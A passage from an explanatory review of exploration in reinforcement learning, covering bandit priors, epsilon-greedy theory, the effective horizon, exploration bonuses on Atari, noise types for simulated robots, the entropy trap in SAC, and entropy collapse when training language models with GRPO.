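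Finally, the number of pulls may be limited, as in a clinical trial. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) keep the greedy rule but start the learner with some imaginary data (*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*). An arm with S payouts in N pulls gets the score (S + α)/(N + β). Suppose that α = β = 2, and that A pays on its first pull and B doesn't. A then scores 1 and B scores 0.67. A plain greedy learner would never return to B. With the imaginary data, A's score drifts down towards 0.5, and the learner tries B again once A's score falls below 0.67.

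A larger α makes it less likely that the learner gives up on the better arm too soon, but it also keeps the learner on bad arms for longer. With two arms and β = 0, the upper limit that Zhou and colleagues derive for the regret is approximately:

R(T) ≈ ½TΔ · exp(−2αΔ/σ²) + α

Here Δ is the gap and σ² is the variance of the better arm's payouts, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for B. The first term comes from runs that end up on the wrong arm, and the second from pulls of the worse arm before the learner drops it.

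| | 1,000 pulls | 10,000 pulls | 1,000,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 7 | 44 | about 4,100 |
| α = 7 | 7 | 8 | 153 |
| α = 13 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

The regret is still linear in every row, but with α = 13 the slope is so small that it is barely visible after a million pulls. These figures are lower than the Lai-Robbins limit because that limit applies to strategies that have to work whatever the payouts are, while an α of 13 suits a gap of 0.1. If B paid 0.51 instead of 0.6, a learner with α = 13 would settle permanently on A in about 18% of runs. Zhou and colleagues also give rules for setting α and β without knowing the payouts or the number of pulls. In their simulations, the tuned greedy learners matched or beat Thompson sampling.

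### Twenty right steps in a row

A bandit gives feedback after every choice, but in longer tasks an agent may need many right actions in a row before it sees any reward. For example, a task might have a chain of 20 steps with two possible actions at each. One action leads to the next step, the other ends the rollout with no reward, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only after completing the last step.

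An agent that picks both actions with equal probability completes the chain with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million rollouts. Epsilon-greedy can do far worse. If ε = 0.1 and the action the agent rates highest is wrong at every step, it takes each right action with probability 0.05 and completes the chain with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. At a million rollouts per second, it would take around three trillion years on average to complete the chain once. Even if the highest-rated action were right at ten of the twenty steps, the agent would succeed only about six times in 10¹⁴ rollouts.

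Exploration that stays consistent over a rollout can avoid this. If the right action is the same at every step, an agent that picks one action at random and repeats it succeeds half the time. If the right action varies, repeating one action fails, but a consistent plan still works. The agent moves along the chain until an untried action ends the rollout, then returns to that step on the next rollout and takes the other action. Each failed rollout rules out one of the 20 wrong actions, so the agent reaches the reward within 21 rollouts.

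Epsilon-greedy cannot deliberately return to a state to explore from it. To try something new at step 12, it must first get through 11 steps, and if its favourite actions do not lead there, it needs 11 lucky draws. An agent that draws one set of value estimates per rollout, like the one with ten network heads, needs fewer lucky draws, because overrating one action at step 12 also raises its estimates for the path to that action. This requires the estimates at different steps to be linked. An agent that tossed a separate coin for every state, and stuck to the results for the whole rollout, would still complete the chain only once in a million rollouts.

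### What epsilon-greedy can guarantee

Epsilon-greedy agents nevertheless learn many long tasks. To find out which, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, devised a measure called the myopic exploration gap. For an agent whose current greedy policy is π, and a task small enough to write out as a table, it is:

g(π) = max over π′ of (V(π′) − V(π))/√c

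V is a policy's expected return, and π′ is any better policy the agent might discover. The number c measures how rarely exploration reaches the relevant situations. If π′ takes some action in some state 100 times as often as the exploring agent does, c is at least 100. The gap is therefore large when a better policy is close to the agent's current behaviour, even if the best policy is far away.

Dann and colleagues prove that an agent quickly drops policies with a large gap. For tasks of H steps, it uses at most on the order of H²d/g² rollouts on policies with a gap of at least g, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how complicated the possible value estimates are. They also construct tasks with S states in which epsilon-greedy needs on the order of S/g² rollouts, so the 1/g² dependence is unavoidable. With A actions per step, g can be as small as (ε/A)^(H/2) times the policy's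 shortfall. In the 20-step chain, 1/g² then contains a factor of (2/0.1)²⁰, again about 10²⁶.

Intermediate rewards can make this number much smaller. One of their examples is a grid with breadcrumbs, each worth a little reward, along the shortest path to the goal. With a breadcrumb every B steps, B replaces H in the exponent. If the 20-step chain had a breadcrumb every four steps, an agent that had learned the way to the fourth one would have to get the last four steps right by chance. It would succeed about once in 360,000 rollouts. With a breadcrumb every two steps, it would succeed about once in 1,000. If the trail leads to the wrong corner of the grid, the agent learns to follow it, and from there the goal is again exponentially hard to find.

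The same analysis shows that a well-chosen ε keeps regret over T rollouts at about T^((h+1)/(h+2)), where h is roughly the number of unlikely actions in a row that the agent needs to find an improvement. Halving the average regret takes eight times as many rollouts when h = 1 and about four million times as many when h = 20. Regret is still sublinear at h = 20, but the average falls too slowly to be practical.

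These guarantees rest on assumptions that a neural network may not meet. The agent must be able to represent the true values of all actions, and must fit its estimates to the data exactly or almost exactly. Dann and colleagues also keep ε fixed throughout a run, but developers often lower it.

### Acting on the results of random play

To see which theories match practice, researchers need to know exactly how hard real tasks are, but for most benchmark games nobody had counted the states. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wrote a program that visits every state of a task and records every transition and reward. They did this for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks have between 3 and 18 actions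 and between tens and tens of millions of states. They last 10 to 200 steps, because the researchers shortened some to keep the tables manageable.

With complete tables, they could calculate the exact value of every action under random play, meaning the average return if the agent takes that action now and then acts at random to the end. Always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, about two thirds. They also ran PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps, for five million time steps on each task.

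| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on random-play values is optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| Greedy on random-play values is not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. The result explains how an agent can learn from random play that never produces a perfect rollout. Random play only has to go better on average after the right action than after the wrong one.

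Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At the first step, GORP tries each action m times, plays randomly to the end of each rollout, and averages the returns for each action. It fixes the action with the highest average, then repeats this at each later step until it has a full sequence of actions. When looking one action ahead is not enough, GORP tries every sequence of k actions before playing randomly, and fixes only the first action of the best sequence.

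For a task with T steps and A actions, GORP uses T²·A^k·m time steps in total, or T²·A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. The worst-case estimate grows like A^T, and the effective horizon replaces T in that exponent.

When the chain has a single reward at the end, a right first action improves random play by only about one success in 500,000 rollouts. GORP needs an enormous m to detect that difference, and the effective horizon is about 20. If every right step instead earns a reward of 1, a single random rollout after each action is enough, because the right action always earns at least one point more than the wrong one. With k = 1 and m = 1, the effective horizon is 1, and GORP solves the chain in 40 rollouts. The same holds if the agent receives all its points at the end of the rollout, so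 delayed rewards are not necessarily hard to learn from.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared how many time steps different theories predict for the 155 tasks with how many PPO and DQN needed. The effective horizon ranked the tasks best, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, versus 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 31, and the worst-case predictions by a factor of about 70 billion. A bound for directed exploration was slightly more accurate for PPO, typically off by a factor of 20, but it ranked the tasks poorly, with a correlation of 0.26.

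Exploration can also start from a better policy than uniform random actions. When the researchers gave PPO a policy pre-trained on human data or on similar tasks, they accurately predicted how much the pre-training would help by recalculating the effective horizon with that policy in place of the random one. In the 20-step chain, a policy that already takes the right action nine times out of ten completes all the steps in 12% of its rollouts, compared with one in a million for uniform random actions.

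The evidence is less clear on reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy. In tasks with a full table, Dann and colleagues' gap is the same with and without shaping, so they attribute its practical benefits to the agent's initial estimates rather than to better exploration. Shaping does change the effective horizon, but in 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the effective horizon's predictions correlated only moderately with the actual change (0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN). An older measure, which counts how many steps ahead an agent must look, did better for DQN (0.70) but worse for PPO (0.20).

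### Tasks with chance in them, and what remains unexplained

GORP memorises a sequence of actions, which fails when the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made the 155 tasks unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at every step that the environment repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. In more than half of these versions, always taking the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterwards, still earned at least 95% of the best possible return.

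Their new algorithm, SQIRL, still collects its data with random actions. It can't average many rollouts from one state, because it may never reach that state again, so it trains a neural network to predict the return from the state and the action. If one step of lookahead isn't enough, it refines the predictions by working backwards over a few steps. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none of the tasks that both failed to solve. The comparison supports the researchers' explanation of why random exploration works, but it doesn't make SQIRL a practical rival to PPO and DQN, because they tuned SQIRL's settings separately for each task.

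PPO also solved tasks that SQIRL could not, so something other than shallow lookahead must be helping it, possibly generalisation. Suppose a green light marked the right action at every step of the chain. An agent that learned this on a five-step chain could apply it to all 20 steps, but the effective horizon would be about 20 with or without the light. The effective horizon is also hard to use in advance, because calculating it exactly requires the full table of the task. It applies only to tasks with a limited set of separate actions, which leaves out most robot control.

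More recently, Slivkins and colleagues extended their decoy test to agents that do no deliberate exploration in long tasks. If quitting the chain at the first step gave a certain reward of 0.1, an agent that always quit would see the same data whether or not there was a reward at the end, so it could keep quitting forever. Where no decoy exists, they guarantee logarithmic regret, but the bound includes the square of the number of policies. The chain has over a million policies, so the guarantee could allow an impractically long learning time.

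*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) shows that an agent can reach a near-optimal policy while collecting data almost entirely with its current policy, without extra random actions. This holds as long as the error in its value estimates stays below (1 − γ)/36 of the target accuracy, where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.99 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the error could be at most about 0.00003, which would be very hard to guarantee for a neural network.

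## Do agents in games and simulated robots learn better with added randomness?

Random actions speed up learning in some tasks and prevent it in others. The guarantees in the previous section are not enough to predict which will happen in a given task. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same agent many times and change only how it explores, give more direct evidence.

### Novelty bonuses against epsilon-greedy

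By 2019, research groups were regularly claiming record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders and dodge enemies for a long time before earning any points. They usually credited directed exploration, which gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. But the groups used different learning algorithms and different amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much the bonuses contributed.

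Ali Taïga and colleagues tested every method with the same agent, Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, and the same 200 million frames of play. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, kept those settings for the other games and ran each method five times.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses easily outperformed epsilon-greedy, which did poorly. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and a pseudo-count, the oldest type of bonus in the comparison, reached 5,000. Every method also scored higher than in its original paper, mostly because those papers used weaker versions of DQN.

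The advantage did not carry over to five of six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. The bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy on those five, and on Gravitar epsilon-greedy beat them by a wide margin. Researchers had classed the games as hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy could not score highly on them. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspected that agents later improved because they learned more from the same experience, not because they explored better.

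The bonuses did harm or made no difference on easy games. In a set of five mostly easy games, the pseudo-count agent did worse than epsilon-greedy on all but one, and the two bonuses based on prediction errors only matched epsilon-greedy. A bonus distorts the reward, a drawback with no benefit when the agent already explores enough. Adding noise to the network's weights doesn't change the reward. This method helped little on Montezuma's Revenge but gave the most consistent results across all the games.

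The comparison put some methods at a disadvantage. It tested random network distillation without other techniques that its inventors had found critical to their score, and some groups were already training for ten times as many frames. A fuller version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga et al., 2020), covered the whole set of Atari games. It concluded that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may owe more to changes in network architecture than to better exploration, and that good results on a single game may have obscured the field's real pace of progress.

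Directed exploration has improved since then, partly because researchers have found out why it failed. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* describes an agent with two policies, one that pursues reward and one that collects data by seeking out places where the agent is unsure of the long-term return. In a U-shaped maze, the exploring policy at first stalled partway because its goal kept changing and a growing share of its network's neurons stopped responding. Partly resetting the network at regular intervals kept it exploring. The finished agent earned higher returns than strong competing exploration methods on difficult robot-control tasks.

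### Variation that comes from learning itself

Epsilon-greedy's good results do not prove that its random actions did the exploring, because training updates can also change which actions an agent chooses. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the action that an agent ranks highest. One update changed the top action in about 9% of states in DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and in about 6% in R2D2, a larger agent. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000, while the true figure is about one.

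A typical run has ten million updates, so the agent's preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Few of these changes can be improvements, because the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update even after the agent's score had levelled off.

The greedy learner with two arms could change its estimate for arm B only by pulling B. But a neural network uses the same weights for every state and action, so an update based on 32 remembered steps also shifts its estimates for other situations. An action the agent has neglected can suddenly become the one it rates highest. When Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear model partway through training, this effect became much smaller.

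To test whether this churn matters for exploration, they trained DoubleDQN on a range of Atari games, with three runs for each setting. In some settings, they removed the random actions by setting ε to 0 after the first 2% of training. In some, they removed most of the churn by having the agent act on an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames (7,500 updates).

| | Acts on the newest network | Acts on the old copy |
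|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | Normal performance | Sometimes worse |
| ε = 0 | Often as good as normal | Collapse in most games |

The old copy also delays the agent's use of what it has learned, but this is unlikely to explain the collapse, since the delay is only 120,000 frames in a run of well over 100 million. The agent needed some source of variation, and in many games either source alone was enough. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so the agent needed much less churn than it normally produces.

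An agent with ε = 0 therefore differs from the greedy learner in the bandit example, because its preferences change constantly. This churn affects whole stretches of behaviour, while epsilon-greedy inserts single random actions that the next greedy action may undo. Churn probably also favours actions with nearly equal estimated values, so the agent should rarely pick one that looks disastrous. But churn may not break a bad habit that the agent rates well above the alternatives, whereas a random action would.

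### Which noise suits a simulated robot

Persistent noise moves a robot farther than independent noise, but whether this helps depends on the task. In Mountain-Car, each push on the car slightly lowers the return and reaching the top adds 100, so an agent that never gets there does best by standing still. In 2022, Hollenstein and colleagues drove the car with noise alone, first independent and then persistent (Ornstein-Uhlenbeck) noise, and got nearly identical returns of −30.2 and −30.4. When they trained agents with the same two kinds of noise, only those with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise learned to climb the hill.

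*Pink Noise Is All You Need* (2023) proposed pink noise, which is moderately persistent, as a general default because it did about as well as choosing the best colour for each task. That study used algorithms that can learn from old data. Hollenstein and colleagues got a different result for PPO, which learns only from data its current policy has just collected. They completed 20,480 training runs on 16 tasks, with eight noise colours, eight amounts of data per update and 20 repetitions of each combination.

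The best colour on average was β = 0.5, halfway between white and pink. It did about as well as the task's best colour in 11 of the 16 tasks, compared with eight for white noise and seven for pink. White noise was the best choice in six tasks, and red noise in one of the mazes. The researchers suggest that persistent noise takes the agent to states its current policy would rarely visit, which makes the data less useful to an algorithm like PPO.

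In June 2026, López and colleagues compared a more recent candidate, the noise modelled on infants' movements, with other noise types on 12 control tasks, using SAC and TD3 and ten runs per setting. The scores below show how many standard deviations each type was above or below the average for the same algorithm and task.

| | White | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | Pink | Red | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | Infant |
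|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.56 | not tested | 0.21 |
| TD3 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.38 | −0.40 | 0.24 |

The infant noise had the highest average with both algorithms, but with TD3 it was only 0.01 ahead of plain white noise. It was the best choice in just one of the 24 combinations of algorithm and task, and it beat white noise in 56% of paired runs, against 50% by chance. Its advantage is that it rarely does badly, while Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was far ahead of everything else on Mountain-Car with TD3, at 2.39, and far behind on balancing a pendulum, at −2.18.

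The largest recent comparison on robot manipulation, by López and Cruz, appeared in November 2026. It covers 6,000 runs on four simulated tasks, with 49 combinations of starting and final noise colour. Persistent noise helped agents learn to move a gripper to a target. Their success rate, averaged over the whole of training, rose from 0.55 with white noise to 0.67 with pink. Noise colour had little consistent effect on pushing a block. Agents learned to pick up and place a block significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 alternatives to white noise. For turning a block in a robot hand, none of the alternatives differed significantly from white noise. No colour significantly raised the success rate at the end of training.

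López and Cruz suggest that persistent noise could hurt when an arm has to grasp something, because the noise also acts on the gripper. It may hold the gripper open or closed for long periods, so the arm seldom closes its fingers at the right moment. One robot may therefore need different noise for different joints, which they have not yet tested.

### Exploration from the chance to retry

Noise and entropy bonuses make an agent vary its behaviour whether or not the task requires it. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) instead start from the premise that the reason to explore is that an agent will meet similar situations again. They score a policy by the best of M attempts rather than by a single one.

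Suppose exactly one of two arms pays 1, and the agent believes that it is arm B with probability 0.75 and arm A with probability 0.25. With one attempt, the best policy always pulls B and earns 0.75 on average. With two attempts, pulling B twice adds nothing. If the policy picks B with probability p each time, its expected best result is:

0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 × (1 − p²)

This is highest at p = 0.75, where it is about 0.81. With three attempts, the best p falls to 0.63. The policy is random because the agent doesn't know which of the two possibilities is true. The objective has no term that rewards randomness itself. Once the agent knows that B pays, the objective becomes 1 − (1 − p)^M, and the best policy pulls B every time. An entropy bonus with a fixed weight would keep the policy random even then.

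In a long task, the agent usually can't return to the same state for several attempts. Nishimori and colleagues therefore use the agent's value estimates in place of retries and treat how much those estimates shift during training as a proxy for uncertainty. They built this into PPO and allowed the number of attempts, m, to take fractional values. On four simplified Atari games, with ten runs each, values of m between 1.2 and 1.4 gave higher scores than PPO with an entropy bonus or a novelty bonus. Smaller and larger values did worse.

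The gain was smaller on Craftax, a large survival game that requires long-term planning. After a billion steps, ordinary PPO reached 9.3% of the maximum reward, PPO with an entropy bonus reached 11.7%, and the retry method reached 11.9% at m = 1.2 but only 10.8% at m = 1.4. The retry method roughly matched a well-tuned entropy bonus, and m still has to be tuned. Nishimori and colleagues say that the method's exploration looked more like ordinary random variation than a systematic search.

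### The entropy trap

An agent that earns a bonus for staying random can learn to prefer situations where precision doesn't matter. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a task that has two steps. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. It then picks a second number. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

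An agent that only wants reward should go to the good state and pick a number near zero. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the value of a state is instead:

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da

This is its soft value, and the integral runs over all the numbers the agent can pick. With α = 1, and ignoring the discount, the two states have these values:

V(good) = log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61

V(bad) = log(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31

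The bad state is worth more because its extra entropy outweighs its lower reward. In the good state, the agent gets a reward of 1 but can spread its choice over a range only 0.2 wide, which gives an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61. In the bad state, it gets a reward of −1 but can spread its choice over the full range of 2, which gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. The bad state therefore has 2.30 more entropy and only 2 less reward.

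More data cannot correct this, because these are the exact values. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the task, its policy settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. They also trained a second value network on the same data without the entropy term, and it correctly ranked the good state higher. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, chose the good state.

A lower α would help here, since the agent prefers the good state when α is below about 0.87. But that threshold depends on the rewards and on how narrow the safe range is, and Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α there are rewards that create the same trap. SAC's automatic adjustment of α does not remove the problem, because it applies one α to all states, including the few where precision matters.

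The same thing happens in realistic control tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC and PPO to fly a simulated four-rotor drone along a straight path. With a simplified model, in which the agent controls only total thrust and pitch, SAC learned quickly. With a realistic model, in which the agent sets the speed of each rotor separately, SAC failed every time and PPO succeeded. At one critical moment the drone needed more thrust from its back rotor, and SAC's policy gave too little to hold it up. SAC also did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle and controlling a four-legged robot.

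To test their explanation, they changed SAC to drop the entropy term wherever the two sets of values disagreed strongly. The modified agent brought the vehicle back onto its track and kept the drone on its path. Comparing the values across all possible actions takes too much computation for robots with many joints, so they present the modified agent as a diagnosis and not a practical algorithm.

Rewarding randomness also helped SAC in three other tasks. In one, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. PPO learned to move towards the wall, and its actions became less random as it did, so it never found the way around. SAC kept trying other directions and got past the wall.

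### The noisy TV

Directed exploration can also trap an agent, as in the earlier example of a screen showing coin tosses that gave a surprise bonus forever. This is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stops exploring a maze to watch static on a television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a screen that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. The second is worse in one respect, because the agent can produce unpredictable images at any time. An agent exploring at random may press the button too, but it gets no surprise bonus that would lead it to keep pressing.

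According to Hou and colleagues, agents whose bonus depends only on their lack of knowledge do leave the television eventually, but only after spending much of their early training on it. They propose paying for progress instead. A second network predicts how large the agent's prediction error was before its latest update, and the bonus is:

bonus = expected log of the old error − log of the new error

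If an update cuts the error in an unfamiliar corridor from 0.8 to 0.4, the bonus is log(0.8/0.4) = log 2, about 0.69. Static that gave an error of 1 before the update still gives an error of 1 afterwards, so its bonus is zero on average. In experiments, agents with this bonus explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents using earlier methods.

Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, also found that standard curiosity bonuses are vulnerable to television static and to randomness in the environment. They build the bonus from a model that learns the range of likely states, and add coloured noise, which is correlated over time, to the bonus. They expected noise that keeps reversing direction to help when a television is present, and persistent noise to help when rewards are rare. In their tests, too, the best colour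 of noise varied with the environment.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A simulated drone that crashes starts again. On real hardware, a random action can break the robot or injure someone, and the agent may then have no later attempt in which to use what it learned. In that case, Nishimori and colleagues' reason for exploring no longer applies.

Fatal mistakes limit what random actions can discover in a game. Suppose that at every step, one of the 18 available actions would end the game. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks that action at random about once in 180 steps, so it has a 0.4% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.01, the chance is 57%. The agent with the higher ε almost never sees the later stages of the game, so it can learn little about them, as Schaul and colleagues point out.

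Independent noise can also harm a robot without causing a crash, because it sends the motors abrupt commands that can cause vibration and wear. López and Cruz found that red noise made command changes during training about a third as abrupt as white noise did, and that the robots learned at least as efficiently overall. They therefore recommend red noise as the default for this kind of robot training. Their evidence comes from simulation, and they measured the commands, not the movements of a physical arm.

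Smoother movement is not always safer. Red noise makes movement smoother, but it also carries a gripper further and is persistent enough that it can push a robot against the limits of its workspace. Near people or fragile objects, small jerky movements might do less damage than a long smooth sweep. Researchers have used state-dependent noise to train real robots directly, but in López and Cruz's comparison it learned the least efficiently of all 50 methods.

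### Which tasks reward randomness

The benefit of added exploration depends mostly on how hard the first reward is to reach. Exploration bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must get a long sequence of actions right before it earns any reward, but they add little where varied behaviour already earns some.

The distance an agent must travel affects which kind of randomness helps. Red noise suits gripper tasks that last 50 to 100 steps, because the arm must travel far in a short time. Over 1,000 steps, the same noise can leave an agent stuck at the edge of its space. With PPO, the best noise also became more persistent as the agent collected more data for each update.

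The best size for the noise depends on how precise the agent has to be. In 2022 experiments on six control tasks, Hollenstein and colleagues found that the size of the noise mattered more than its type or how it changed over time. Mountain-Car needed large noise, while a walking robot needed very small noise. The wrong noise could stop a simulated hopping robot from learning at all. Larger noise generally led agents to visit more states, but in most of the tasks, agents that visited more states ended up performing worse. For tasks like these, it is better to explore near a behaviour that already works.

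An agent's need for variation also changes as it learns. Hollenstein and colleagues got better and more consistent results when they reduced the noise during training. López and Cruz found that the colour of the noise late in training had no significant effect on learning. By then SAC had reduced the size of its own noise, so the colour affected only how smoothly the robot moved.

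## Does randomness help language models learn to reason?

In games and robot simulations, extra randomness helped most when the first reward was hard to reach. Language models being trained to solve math problems or write software face a similar difficulty, because they usually learn from verifiable rewards, given only for a finished answer. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however good the working was.

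A language model's environment adds no randomness. When the model picks a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Unless the developer alters the model itself, two attempts at the same problem differ only because the model draws its tokens at random.

### Comparing attempts with each other

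Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward R_i with the group's average:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. In a group of 16 attempts, the advantages are:

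| Correct attempts | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A single success among many failures has a strong effect on training, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every advantage is zero. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of containing a success, so the model learns nothing from the other 98.4% of groups. It would need about 63 groups on average to produce one success, and a single group would need almost 700 attempts to have an even chance of containing one.

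Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on a widely used set of 17,000 mathematical problems. The model found a correct answer within 32 attempts for fewer than half of them. Many training systems discard unsolved problems to save computing time, which removes the ones the model could learn the most from.

### Why the attempts become alike

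Policy entropy usally falls quickly during this kind of training. If it falls so far that the model hardly varies its attempts, researchers call this entropy collapse. The attempts in each group then tend to be all correct or all incorrect, so more of the advantages are zero.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* which updates lower entropy. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, for an entropy of 0.33. Reinforcing the likely token or penalising the unlikely one might change the split to 95 and 5, lowering entropy to 0.20. Reinforcing the unlikely token or penalising the likely one might change it to 80 and 20, raising entropy to 0.50. Correct answers consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, so reinforcing them mostly lowers entropy. In the paper's experiments, entropy collapsed rapidly when the model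 trained only on correct attempts and stayed high when it trained only on wrong ones.

Cui and colleagues gave a related explanation earlier in 2025. They linked the collapse to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, so entropy falls fastest when the model already favours the tokens that earn the highest advantages. Hao and colleagues object that the estimate based on this covariance assumes equal entropy across all problems in a batch. In their training runs, that estimate had almost no correlation with the measured changes in entropy (0.05 at most). Their own estimate had a correlation of about 0.4, so it also leaves much unexplained.

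Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under different settings to measure three influences on entropy. The first is clipping, a rule that limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Clipping usually stops training from raising the probability of a token in a correct attempt once it reaches 1.2 times its earlier value, and from lowering the probability of a token in a wrong attempt once it falls to 0.8 times that value. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 prevented entropy from collapsing, while lowering the lower limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse.

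The upper limit never affects a token at 90%, because it can become at most 1.11 times as probable, but a token at 10% reaches the limit at 12%. The limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens in correct answers, and reinforcing those tokens raises entropy.

The second influence is the number of updates per batch of attempts. More updates pushed entropy further in whichever direction it was already moving. They also raised the reward on the training problems, but improved accuracy on related test problems by less than 1%. The third is the variety of the training problems. Entropy fell further when Jin and colleagues used fewer problems, and usually also when they chose similar ones. Even so, a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

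### When lower entropy goes with better answers

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently fall with entropy, although it should if entropy collapse always did harm. They trained a model on mathematics alone and tracked its average accuracy on several tests. Accuracy on programming problems tended to be higher when entropy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The correlation was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and 0.09 on four other mathematics tests.

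These numbers don't show that lower entropy made the programs better, because entropy falls and skill grows over the same training run. In a more direct test, Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy dropped below its starting level. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed, so it could evidently improve without losing its variety. Models with collapsed entropy were also overconfident, and the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers were closer together.

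Some evidence suggests that making a model more certain can help. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models are unusually uncertain at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences that check earlier work. They add a term to each token's advantage that grows with the model's uncertainty, up to half the original advantage. In a correct attempt, the uncertain choices therefore get the strongest reinforcement, and the model becomes more certain of them. They report longer answers and better accuracy on several mathematics tests.

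Other groups had less success with this approach. Hao and colleagues found that it can speed up the collapse when entropy is already falling. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 43.5% with a version of this approach and 44.2% without it.

Lower entropy can help a model on some problems and hurt it on others. Suppose the right method for one problem has a probability of 60%, and training raises this to 95%. Entropy falls, and the model solves the problem more often. On another problem, the right method has a probability of 2%, and training on other problems reduces it to 0.1%. Entropy falls again, but the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes the right method drops from 28% to 1.6%. Average accuracy can rise because the first kind of problem outweighs the second, even as the model becomes much less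 likely to learn to solve the second kind. A developer may therefore want high entropy early in training and low entropy at the end, much as robot agents did better when the noise shrank during training.

### Entropy bonuses and higher temperatures

An entropy bonus is the most obvious remedy, but it works less well for language models than for game-playing agents. Jiang and colleagues tried two bonus weights when training a 7-billion-parameter model. A weight of 0.001 was safe, but at 0.005 the model was producing mostly meaningless text after 40 training steps, and its first-token probabilities were nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary. Researchers call this an entropy explosion.

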